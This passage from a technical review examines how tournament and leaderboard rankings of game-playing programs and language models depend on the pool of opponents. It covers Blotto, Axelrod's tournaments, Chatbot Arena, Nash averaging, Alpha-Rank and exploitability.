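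The "all games" pool was also narrower than its name suggests. The players met in only 72 of the 190 possible pairings, and the public programs never played one another. Most of the public programs played about 1,000 games against Stockfish and 3,000 against Badanin's three programs. About three quarters of the evidence about them therefore came from games against three opponents developed from the same pretrained network.

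The top seven programs kept the same order under both methods. In the fit to all games, the seventh was 228 points ahead of the eighth. The order changed only among the lower-ranked programs, whose ratings were closer together.

### Colonel Blotto with people and language models

In the game Colonel Blotto, players divide a limited budget between several contests. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two presidential candidates each split 100 campaign trips between nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the candidate who wins more states wins the match. Every split loses to some other split, so there is no best one to submit.

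Each entrant submitted one fixed split for each tournament, and every split played every other once. The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second had 207, plus one entry from each of several language models. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from language models, which were mostly 2025 releases such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A split of 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips won the first two tournaments. In the second it scored 187 points to the runner-up's 172.5. In the third it came fourth with 350, behind a winner on 357 that hadn't made the top ten in either earlier tournament. Two fixed splits always produce the same result when they meet, so luck during play can't explain the change. But people could revise their entries between tournaments, so the language models weren't the only difference between the pools.

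The average number of states won changes more. Dagaev and colleagues grouped the splits by how many states received more than 11 trips, since an even division gives each state about 11. The table shows the averages for human entries, where 4.5 is an even result.

| States with more than 11 trips | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.36 | 4.63 | 5.62 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 |
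| 6 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 |

These groups finished the third tournament in exactly the reverse of their order in the first. Many language models divided their trips almost evenly among the states. Sending 12 trips to each of eight states and 4 to the ninth beats a near-even split, winning seven or eight states. The top row covers only about three people in each tournament, but the row below it covers more and shows the same pattern.

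Yet the near-even splits didn't win the third tournament, because ranking depended on matches won, and winning a match takes only a narrow majority of the states. Of the 30 top-ten places across the three tournaments, 29 went to splits that gave more than 11 trips to exactly five states. The kind of split that did well hardly changed with the pool of opponents, although the pool did affect which of these splits came first.

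### Tit for Tat and the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the repeated game they make this choice many times, so they can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Axelrod ranked programs by average points. If his results matrix had recorded only wins and draws, Tit for Tat would have had no wins, because it can never outscore its opponent within a match.

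*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 reruns of the tournament using the recovered original code for its 63 entries. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won 31%. The pool was the same every time, so the winner varied because some programs make random choices.

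They then took 209 programs from a modern software library and tested every way of adding one, two, three or four of them to the pool, which gave almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Knight and colleagues do not explain the odd increase at four. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 63%, because the expanded tournaments used results averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes much of the luck.

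A pool made up mainly of Axelrod's entrants favoured Tit for Tat because the entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the entries cooperated 75% of the time. Copies of a strategy help its score more here than in a contest with one winner and one loser, because two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3 points a round each, more than the 2.88 that Tit for Tat averaged over the whole tournament.

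When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 programs at once, the best entry from Axelrod's tournament was Borufsen's, not Tit for Tat, and it came only 16th. Researchers had trained most of the leading programs automatically. These programs cooperated with strong opponents but exploited weak ones, which few programs in the original tournament had done.

Glynatsi and Knight drew random pools of 3 to 195 entrants from a library of 195 programs. They ran 45,686 tournaments under four sets of rules. Under rules close to Axelrod's, Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table. The 15 best programs typically finished in the top 8%, so some programs do well against many pools. But ten of those 15 came from a project that had trained its programs against the same library, so random pools from it can't show how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

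### Stable ratings in SocialGym

He and colleagues checked whether their ratings depended on the opponents. They refitted each model's overall rating three times, using only its results against the top three, middle four or bottom three models, while holding the opponents' ratings fixed. The ratings moved by 8 Elo points on average, which is small compared with the models' range of 922 to 1122.

They also grouped each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker, and compared its actual win rate against each group with the rate its rating predicted. In 21 of 25 cases, the two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. The largest gaps were about 4 points. GPT-4o won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini, where the ratings predicted 42%, and Gemma3-4B won 51% against weaker models instead of the predicted 55%.

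This is good evidence that the strength of the opposition didn't distort the overall ratings much, but the win-rate test is fairly easy to pass because its predictions come from a statistical model fitted to the same results. The fit makes each AI system's predicted total nearly equal to its actual total. GPT-5-mini faced only weaker opponents, so its win rate against them had to be close to the prediction. Grouping opponents with different styles could also hide a strong advantage against one and a weakness against another.

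Changing the games had a much larger effect than changing the opponents. The next table compares the ranking in each family of games with the overall ranking. The last column estimates the correlation expected if the two rankings differed only because of noise.

| Family of games | Correlation with overall ranking | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles, such as Werewolf | 0.96 | 0.97 |
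| Social strategy, such as Survivor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Short strategic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Economic games | 0.04 | 0.82 |

Gemma3-4B came third in bluffing, while the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. Qwen3-1.7B was last overall but first in three individual games, including Sheriff of Nottingham, which involves bribing an inspector. The economic ranking is less certain because it is based on two games, and only GPT-5-mini was clearly separated from the other models.

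Bargaining shows why larger models didn't always do better. The player with more tokens at the end won, so accepting the smaller share of a split earned a player tokens but gave the opponent more. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of such offers and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%.

The ranking also changed with the role the models played. In the six hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. Some of this difference comes from the rules, since one side can have an advantage even when everyone moves at random. But The Resistance is balanced under random play, and GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B were stronger on opposite sides of it, so that difference comes from the models themselves.

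A stable overall rating can also hide how much a model's win rate in a single role depends on its opponent. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its matches as the werewolves against the other models, but only 37% when the villagers were also GPT-5-mini.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of fragility in voting arenas by asking how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' ratings, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings to confirm the result.

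In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to models ranked far below it, at 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large influence because a Bradley-Terry fit adjusts ratings based on the difference between actual and expected scores. A loss to a very weak opponent is almost a full point below the expected score, compared with half a point for a loss to an equal opponent.

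Removing a few results can also change the leader in rankings other than voting arenas. In a dataset of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive, as changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments.

This fragility shows that the leaders were almost tied. It doesn't depend on who entered, because every model stays in the pool. It also differs from ordinary sampling error, because the method selects the most damaging votes. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the clone example, by contrast, the results are exact, and the ranking changes only because someone enters another agent.

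### Why the pool matters more in some tournaments

The findings are consistent with one another once we account for how far apart the agents are in skill, how much of the results no rating can explain, and how closely matched the top agents are.

Changing the opponents is less likely to alter a ranking when the agents differ greatly in skill. Badanin's top seven chess programs were so far ahead that none of the others overtook them when the opponents changed. Closely matched agents can change places more easily. In the third Blotto tournament, 7 points out of a possible 413 separated first place from fourth. In the prisoner's dilemma reruns, Tit for Tat averaged 2.88 points a round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.86.

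How much a new opponent can change the ranking depends on how much of the results ratings can't explain. Adding a copy of an existing agent changes the gap between two other agents' total scores by the difference between their win rates against that agent. If the results are additive, meaning that ratings fully explain them, the stronger of the two always has the higher win rate, so their order stays the same. In Blotto, where players split their forces across battlefields and every split loses to some other split, the weaker agent can easily have the higher win rate.

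SocialGym's overall ratings combine 18 competitive games, and a model's advantage over a particular opponent in one game may disappear in another. This would help explain why the overall ratings barely moved. If so, the ratings for any single game may be less stable than the average. The stability test used the overall ratings, so it can't settle how stable a Werewolf or bargaining ranking would be.

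The size of the pool also matters. In a balanced tournament with 39 agents, one newcomer can change the gap between two closely matched agents' average scores by at most about 2.6 percentage points, and only if one of them always beats the newcomer and the other never does. This helps explain why the order of unchanged models hardly changed when new ones joined Game Arena. Adding a whole family of similar models can have a much larger effect.

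### Checks that organisers can run

Three checks need no new matches, because they reuse the results matrix.

In a leave-one-out test, the organisers remove each agent in turn and refit the ratings. In the original negotiators' tournament, removing A puts B first, removing B puts C first, removing C leaves A first, and removing D produces a three-way tie. Such large changes show that the ranking depends on exactly who entered. Removing all of a developer's models together is also useful, because removing only one of several near-copies may change very little.

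To refit by opponent group, the organisers recalculate an agent's rating from its results against one group of opponents at a time, keeping the opponents' ratings fixed. On the scale where A's original rating is 1576, its recalculated rating is 1667 against B alone, 1401 against C alone and 1738 against D alone. Grouping opponents by strength, as He and colleagues did, detects ratings that depend on weak opponents. Grouping them by developer or style is more likely to detect counter-strategies.

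To add a clone of an agent, the organisers copy its row and column in the matrix, enter 50% for the clone's matches against the original, and refit the ratings. Repeating this for every agent produces a table like the one at the start of this section. If the leader changes, the organisers can report the agents involved as a group instead of naming a single winner.

Each check also needs a bootstrap, because nearly tied systems can change places by chance. Passing the checks doesn't show that the pool includes every relevant style of play. If only A, B and D had entered, A would have stayed first no matter which of the others were removed or how many clones were added, even though C would have beaten A in 70% of their matches.

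## Ratings computed from an equilibrium

Equilibrium ratings treat the results matrix as a game and use its solution to set how much each opponent counts. Organisers can then keep clones from affecting the ranking without deleting them by hand, which would require deciding how similar two agents must be to count as copies.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the best-known method, *Nash averaging*, in 2018. It is based on a game in which two players each secretly pick an agent from the pool, and the two agents play a match. The first player's payoff is their agent's win rate minus one half, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. Each player may pick at random, with any probabilities.

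In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing their proportions while the other player's stay the same. This game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so it always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same mix of agents. An agent's rating is its expected payoff against that mix, which is never positive.

These are the payoffs for the four negotiators:

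| Payoff of row against column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| **B** | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| **C** | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.25 |
| **D** | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |

D loses to everyone, so try a mix that leaves it out and gives weights p, q and r to A, B and C. Every agent in the mix has to earn the same payoff against it, or the player would drop the worse ones. That common payoff is zero, which gives three equations:

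A: 0.20q − 0.20r = 0

B: 0.20r − 0.20p = 0

C: 0.20p − 0.20q = 0

All three weights must be equal, so each is one third. D's payoff against this mix is −(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.25)/3 = −0.25, which confirms that neither player would gain by using D. The ratings are therefore 0 for A, B and C, and −0.25 for D. A loses its lead because results against D now have no weight.

Adding a clone of C doesn't change any of the ratings. C and its clone split the one-third share that C had, and A and B keep one third each. In the ranking by totals, however, the same clone moved A from first place to third.

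C's one-third weight can be split between C and its clone in any proportion, so the new game has many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. This equilibrium is unique and gives each copy a sixth.

They also use log-odds as payoffs instead of win rates minus one half. In this example the mix is the same either way, because the three wins in the cycle are equally lopsided, and D's rating becomes −1.23. The choice of payoff affects the mix when the wins differ. If A beat B 80% of the time instead of 70%, C's weight would rise to 43% with win rates and 45% with log-odds, while A, B and C would all still have a rating of 0. C gains weight from A's improvement because B becomes a riskier pick and more of C is needed to counter A. The weights therefore reflect how much each agent matters as an opponent, and they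 are a poor guide to which agent is best.

Balduzzi and colleagues state that redundant agents don't affect the highest-entropy mix, but this is false when different agents tie at the top. Suppose X and Y split their matches evenly, X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats Z 90%. The highest-entropy mix is half X and half Y, and Z's rating is −0.25. Adding a clone of Y changes the highest-entropy mix to a third each for X, Y and the clone. Y and its clone together have two thirds of the weight, so Z's rating drops to −0.30. Exact ties between different agents are rare in measured win rates, so the flaw seldom matters in a two-player results matrix. It matters much more in games with three or more players, which often have many equilibria.

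### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank replaces the two imaginary players with an evolving population. Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Bailey used it for the carbon-market dialogues. The method works in four steps.

1. Start with a population of m players who all use the same agent.
2. Let one player switch to a different agent, chosen at random from the pool.
3. Let players copy one another, with a preference for agents that earn more, until everyone uses the newcomer or nobody does. Then return to the second step.
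4. Calculate the share of time that the population spends on each agent in the long run. That share is the agent's score.

The chance that a newcomer takes over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is the newcomer's advantage in average payoff over the agent it is replacing, and α sets how strongly players prefer the better earner. If the two agents are equal, the chance is 1/m.

When α is very large, the population always moves to a newcomer that beats the current agent and never moves to one that loses to it. Among the four negotiators, a population using A can move only to C, from C only to B, and from B only to A. A population using D leaves and never returns. The population keeps cycling through A, C and B, spending a third of its time on each, which matches the Nash weights.

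A smaller α gives different long-run shares. With ten players and α = 1, C has a 22% chance of taking over from A, while A has a 3% chance of taking over from C. The long-run shares are 34% for A, 29% for B, 34% for C and 3% for D. B has a smaller share than A and C because it beats D less often than they do, so D takes over from B more often and B takes over from D less often. Reports of alpha-Rank scores should therefore include α.

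Adding a clone also changes Alpha-Rank's ratings. With a large α and a clone of C in the pool, two agents can replace A instead of one, so a population using A switches away from it twice as fast. The long-run shares become 40% for B and 20% each for A, C and the clone. B now ranks first on its own, as it did in the totals with the same clone.

Its main advantages are that it gives one answer without requiring a choice between equilibria, and that it extends to games with several players and different roles. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare search programs that language models had helped to write with 15 established ones in more than 400 environments, where win rates can form cycles and scoring scales differ.

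### A game between a prompt and two models

Voting arenas have a second source of redundancy. Visitors can send in many similar prompts, and a model that is good at them will rise in the ranking. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore treat evaluation as a game for three players:

- The *prompt* player picks a prompt and earns more when the two models' answers differ clearly in quality.
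- The *king* picks a model and earns more when its answer is better.
- The *rebel* also picks a model and earns the opposite of the king's payoff, except that it always gets the worst payoff, −1, for picking the same model as the king.

The exception stops both model players from settling on the same model, which would leave the prompt player with no models to tell apart. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff changes if the king switches to that model while the other players keep their equilibrium strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, models the king already uses score 0, and the rest score 0 or less.

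This game isn't zero-sum, and it can have many equilibria with different ratings. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to driving, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which to use. Their method starts with each player mixing its options evenly, then gradually concentrates those mixes along a path that leads to an equilibrium.

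An ordinary even mix would let clones affect the result again. If a player has one copy of option A and nine copies of option B, an even mix puts 90% of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues replace standard entropy with *affinity entropy*, which measures how similar options' payoffs are and counts exact copies as one option. The starting mix is then half A and half B, however many copies there are.

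They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of the prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst. By 250 copies, the model's Elo ranking had dropped well below first place, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the added copies changed the equilibrium rankings too.

Because the added prompts were exact copies, the method guarantees a stable ranking, and the test mainly confirms that the solver works. The guarantee doesn't cover the harder case of prompts that are similar but not identical, though Liu and colleagues report that the rankings changed only gradually in that case. The experiment is weak evidence of which model was best, since the judge was also the top-ranked model. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers, and solving for an equilibrium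 can't remove a bias already in the results.

The same work tests what the ratings reward by simulating developers who repeatedly submit models designed to get the top rating. Each model has a separate level for each skill. Over 32 trials, models that maximised Elo became increasingly specialised in the skills that happened to be common in the starting prompts. Choosing new prompts by how well they separated the models on average made this worse. Models that maximised equilibrium ratings stayed more balanced, because once the leading models had mastered one skill, the weight moved to prompts that tested others.

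### Deviation ratings

In 2025, Marris and colleagues introduced *deviation ratings*, which don't need entropy to choose an equilibrium. They use a looser kind of equilibrium, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A hypothetical coordinator draws choices for all the players at once, so their choices can be linked. The coordinator's method of drawing choices is an equilibrium if no player would do better, on average, by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed option.

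The method rates each option by how much a player would gain by deviating to it. It finds the plan that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes that value, and repeats this with the next largest until every gain is fixed. Adding a clone of an option changes no rating, because the clone's gain is always identical to the original's and so only repeats a condition that the plan already meets.

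For the four negotiators, deviation ratings equal the Nash averages of 0, 0, 0 and −0.25. The two methods can differ when there are several equilibria to choose from. Linked choices can also produce more ties. Liu and colleagues also calculated ratings from a coarse correlated equilibrium, selected with affinity entropy. The top three of their 17 models tied for first in these ratings but had different ratings in the Nash version.

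### The Werewolf leaderboard

Google published a Werewolf leaderboard dated 22 January 2026 that ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". Models are hard to rate in Werewolf because the eight players form two unequal teams. Two players are werewolves, and the other six are a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, a Doctor, who can protect one player, and four ordinary villagers. A model's raw win rate therefore depends partly on which roles it was given.

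The rules also affect the balance between villagers and werewolves. *Game Arena* reports tests in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats, with 500 games for each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73.4% of games. The Seer could announce their role at once and the Doctor could protect them every night, which left the werewolves with little they could do. Game Arena then changed the rules so that the Doctor could not protect the same player two nights in a row, tied votes eliminated no one, and the speaking order rotated. Under these rules, the villagers won 56.7% of games.

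The Werewolf ratings build on Liu and colleagues' framework. These are the results from 31,472 games:

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 |
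| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro's interval includes zero, and every other model's interval lies below zero. In a rating based on gains from switching, this suggests that Gemini 3 Pro has most of the weight in the equilibrium. If so, the other scores mostly show how much a player loses by replacing it with another model. The range of scores may look narrow because one model fills only one of eight seats.

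The rating can also be split into contributions from each role. Weak play as the Seer, who must pass on secret information without attracting suspicion, lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

*Game Arena* compares these ratings with a version of Elo for groups and with OpenSkill, a system similar to TrueSkill. The rankings were broadly the same, but the equilibrium ratings had narrower intervals and separated the top models better. This shows that they are more repeatable on this data, but not that they are more accurate. The similar rankings suggest that cycles and clones had little effect on the order of these eight models, so the breakdown by role is the more useful addition here.

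### Voting methods

Another family of methods treats each task or match as a vote that ranks the agents taking part, and combines these votes with a voting rule. Only the order of the agents matters, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game are worth a point in another.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization* gives each agent a rating and charges a penalty for every result that the ratings contradict:

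penalty = 1 / (1 + e^((winner's rating − loser's rating)/τ))

The penalty is near 0 when the winner is rated much higher than the loser and near 1 when the loser is rated much higher. The method searches for the ratings with the smallest total penalty. When τ is small, this total is close to the number of results that the ratings contradict. The penalty for an upset never exceeds 1, whereas in a Bradley-Terry fit it keeps growing with the gap in ratings. This makes Soft Condorcet Optimization less sensitive to a few freak results, such as the two votes whose removal changed the leader in Chatbot Arena.

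Suppose each pair of negotiators plays 100 matches, 600 in all. Ranking the negotiators by average score gives the order A, C, B, D, which contradicts 245 matches. Three other orders contradict only 205: A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D. Each goes against one of the three results in the cycle, while the order by average score goes against two. But these three orders tie, so counting contradictions gives no reason to choose one over the others.

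Adding a clone of C breaks the tie. The order B, C, A, D, with the clone next to C, now contradicts 340 of 1,000 matches, while the other two orders contradict 380. So choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions isn't clone-proof.

Some voting rules do better. *Ranked Pairs* goes through the head-to-head wins from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. With the original win rates, the three margins in the cycle are equal, so the rule needs a tie-break. If C beat A 65% of the time instead of 70%, the rule would accept A over B and B over C, then reject C over A, giving the ranking A, B, C, D. Lanctot and colleagues point out that clones can't change which agent Ranked Pairs puts first.

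The voting rule *maximal lotteries* solves a game whose payoffs are the margins between candidates. This is the same calculation as Nash averaging with win rates minus one half, so voting theory and game theory arrive at the same clone-proof method. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) also combines the two fields. It gave each Atari-playing agent one of four grades in each game, according to which quarter of the ranking the agent finished in. It then applied voting rules to these grades to find a mix of agents that performs well even when the games are chosen to be difficult.

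Even clone-proof voting rules usually protect only against copied candidates, so the same prompt submitted 500 times counts as 500 votes. Liu and colleagues argue that this protection is too weak for a voting arena, where anyone can add prompts. Ignoring repeated votes would defeat the purpose of an election, though, because an election is meant to measure how many people share a view.

### The argument for ignoring clones

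The case for a clone-proof rating has three premises:

1. An exact copy of an entrant provides no new information about how well the other agents play.
2. A rating of strength should change only in response to information about strength.
3. Organisers can't reliably find and remove copies themselves.

If all three are true, the rating method should be unaffected by copies.

The third premise is the easiest to accept, because related models can play almost alike without being exact copies. Balduzzi and colleagues add that if a method handles redundancy automatically, organisers can include every agent and task they have without having to argue over which to leave out.

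The first premise is true of the agents' skill, but the number of copies can show how often an agent will meet each opponent. If half of all buyers in a real market use the same model, a seller will meet that model half the time, and the seller's results against it should count for half. A person choosing a negotiator for that market needs an average weighted by how common each opponent is. The second premise doesn't apply to them, because they aren't asking for a rating of strength that is independent of the market.

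Even someone who accepts all three premises doesn't have to use an equilibrium. An organiser could rank agents by their worst result against any opponent, and adding exact copies of agents wouldn't change that ranking either. A, B and C would tie on 30%, and D would come last on 10%. The case for using an equilibrium instead depends on assuming that the opponent can pick any agent in the pool, or an unpredictable mix of them, and wants to win. That assumption is sensible for poker or security testing. It suits a customer-service negotiation less well, because most opponents there didn't choose their bargaining style to beat a particular agent.

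### Objections and replies

**Ties at the top.** Every agent in the equilibrium mix gets the same rating, so there is often no single winner. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents and 54 Atari games in 2018, human players tied for first place with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the programs had seemed superior because the set of games suited them. A tie is also the right measure of overall strength for the negotiators in the cycle, but it is less helpful to someone who has to pick one. That person can instead use the results matrix to choose according to the opponents they expect.

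**The equilibrium may give weight to only a few agents.** If A is removed from the example, B gets all the weight because it beats both C and D. The ratings are then 0 for B, −0.10 for D and −0.20 for C, so D comes second although C beats it in 75% of their matches. Nash averaging has become a test against one fixed opponent and has all the weaknesses of such a test. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' data, a small group of prompts that separated the strongest models had a large influence on the ratings.

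The problem is worst for agents below the top. Sorting them into layers, as Czarnecki and colleagues did, reduces it. B then ranks first, C second and D third, which is a better order but doesn't show how large the gaps are. Agents within a layer still tie, as A, B and C would in the full pool.

**Noise in a single cell.** The weights can change abruptly when one win rate crosses 50%. In the table, only A's win rate against C changes.

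| A's win rate against C | Weights on A, B and C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 49% | 49%, 2%, 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 51% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

B drops from a tie for first at 49% to a clear third at 51%, although none of its own results have changed. With 100 matches per pair, the win rate has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to distinguish these two cases. A's average score would change by less than one point.

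Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the jump and prove a weaker kind of stability. If every payoff is wrong by at most some small amount, no agent can gain more than that amount against the calculated mix. For example, if the recorded rate is 49% and the true rate is 51%, A's true payoff against the calculated mix is only about 0.01. This is reassuring for someone choosing which mix of agents to use, but not for someone who wants to know B's rating.

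A bootstrap would at least reveal the problem, because B's interval would run from about −0.20 to 0. Smoothing the players' choices, so that they favour better agents without switching completely, prevents the jump, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that this version is no longer clone-proof. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) instead predicts the payoffs for each kind of task and corrects the predictions with the recorded verdicts before solving for an equilibrium. Better estimates make a wrong jump less likely, but a pair that is truly close to 50% will still be sensitive.

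In a two-player game with opposite payoffs, finding an equilibrium is a standard linear-programming problem that a laptop can solve for hundreds of agents. With more players, or payoffs that aren't opposite, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard in the worst case. Coarse correlated equilibria avoid most of this difficulty, and Liu and colleagues say their methods can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware.

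Collecting the results is often the bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues used eight judgments for each prompt and pair of models, which comes to 544,000 judgments for 500 prompts and 136 pairs. The problem is far worse in Werewolf, where a pool of eight models can fill the roles in 760,320 ways if models can appear more than once, even ignoring order within a role. Most of these line-ups can't have occurred in 31,472 games. *Game Arena* instead estimates a number for each model in each role, which may miss pairs of models that work unusually well or badly together.

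**Organisers can't choose the weights.** The equilibrium sets them from the results alone. If most real opponents bargain like D, A's 90% win rate against D is worth far more than B's 60%, yet Nash averaging rates A and B as equals. Organisers may also have good reasons to give some tasks more weight than others, and Balduzzi and colleagues list being unable to do so among the method's limits.

One way to restore it is to add a penalty that keeps the mix close to weights chosen in advance. A strong penalty gives nearly the chosen weights, and a weak one gives nearly the equilibrium. But the organisers then have to justify those weights, and if each entrant gets an equal share, clones affect the ratings again. For a known population of opponents, it is simpler to estimate how common each type is and take a weighted average of the results. Publishing the full matrix lets each user do this with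 their own weights.

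## Testing against populations and purpose-built opponents

A weighted average of an agent's results estimates how it will do against the opponents it is likely to meet, but not how badly a determined opponent could beat it. Suppose every other entrant in a rock-paper-scissors tournament picks scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. An agent that always plays rock wins 60% of its rounds and draws 20%, for a score of 70%, while an agent that picks at random scores 50%. But an opponent that always plays paper beats the rock player every time, and no opponent can expect more than 50% against the random one.

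*Exploitability* measures this second kind of weakness. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability = (highest average payoff that any opponent can get against the agent) − (what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly)

With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the rock player's exploitability is 1 point per round and the random player's is 0. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy of the game itself always has an exploitability of 0. The equilibrium mixes in the previous section may be exploitable, because they are based on results between particular agents. No agent in the pool can beat an even mix of A, B and C on average, but an agent outside it might. An agent with an exploitability of 0 can also miss chances to win. The random player, for example, gains nothing on average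 against opponents that overuse scissors.

In small games, a computer can find the best possible opponent exactly, as Li and colleagues did when they tested search programs in games with hidden information. In larger games, testers have to search for an opponent that does well and may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

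*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both quantities with a pool of 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately simple, while others look for patterns in the opponent's moves. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a program can win at most 1,000 points.

An agent's *population return* is its average score per match against the pool. Its *within-population exploitability* is the most that any program in the pool wins from it. The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

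| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| Halbot | 212 | 176 | 36 |
| Russrocker4 | 172 | 530 | −357 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 | 135 |
| Randbot (plays at random) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Russrocker4 has the eighth-highest return and Shofar the eleventh, but Shofar ranks fifth on the aggregate score and Russrocker4 ranks 29th. Greenberg has the highest return and is almost as hard to exploit as a random player, so an agent can do well on both return and exploitability. Weighting the two measures equally is a choice, and it places Randbot 17th, ahead of 26 programs, even though Randbot can't exploit any opponent.

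The pool misses many weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight learning agents against each program, using two algorithms and four memory lengths, and took the best result. These results averaged 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the best opponent in the pool. One program, Pibot, plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi. An opponent that knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds, but the best program in the pool wins only 81 points against it.

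The same caution applies to the study's language model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, predicted the opponent's next move from the match history, and the software played the move that beats the predicted one. This agent had a return of 201 and a within-population exploitability of 46, which would place it fourth in the pool. But because it always acted on the most likely prediction and never randomised, an opponent with a copy of the model and its prompt could work out each move in advance and win nearly every round.

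### Comparing whole populations

When agents beat one another in a cycle, a developer may do better with several agents than with one. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) propose a way to compare two groups of agents. Each side secretly picks one agent from its group. *Relative population performance* is the expected result when both sides follow an equilibrium strategy for making that choice.

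Suppose one company owns negotiators A and B from the earlier example, and another owns C and D. The first company should send A one time in seven and B the rest of the time. It then wins 64% of matches whichever negotiator the other company sends. The second company's best reply is to send C three times in seven and D the other four. It uses D, the weakest of the four negotiators, more than C because B is better at beating C.

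Adding an agent to a group cannot lower the group's performance, because the group doesn't have to use it. If a single rating per agent predicted every result, the comparison would depend only on the best agent in each group. But the measure ignores how well a group exploits weak play. Balduzzi and colleagues describe groups of rock-, paper- and scissors-like agents that differ only in how decisively each agent wins against the one it beats. All the groups tie at equilibrium, though the more decisive ones would score higher against an opponent that only played rock.

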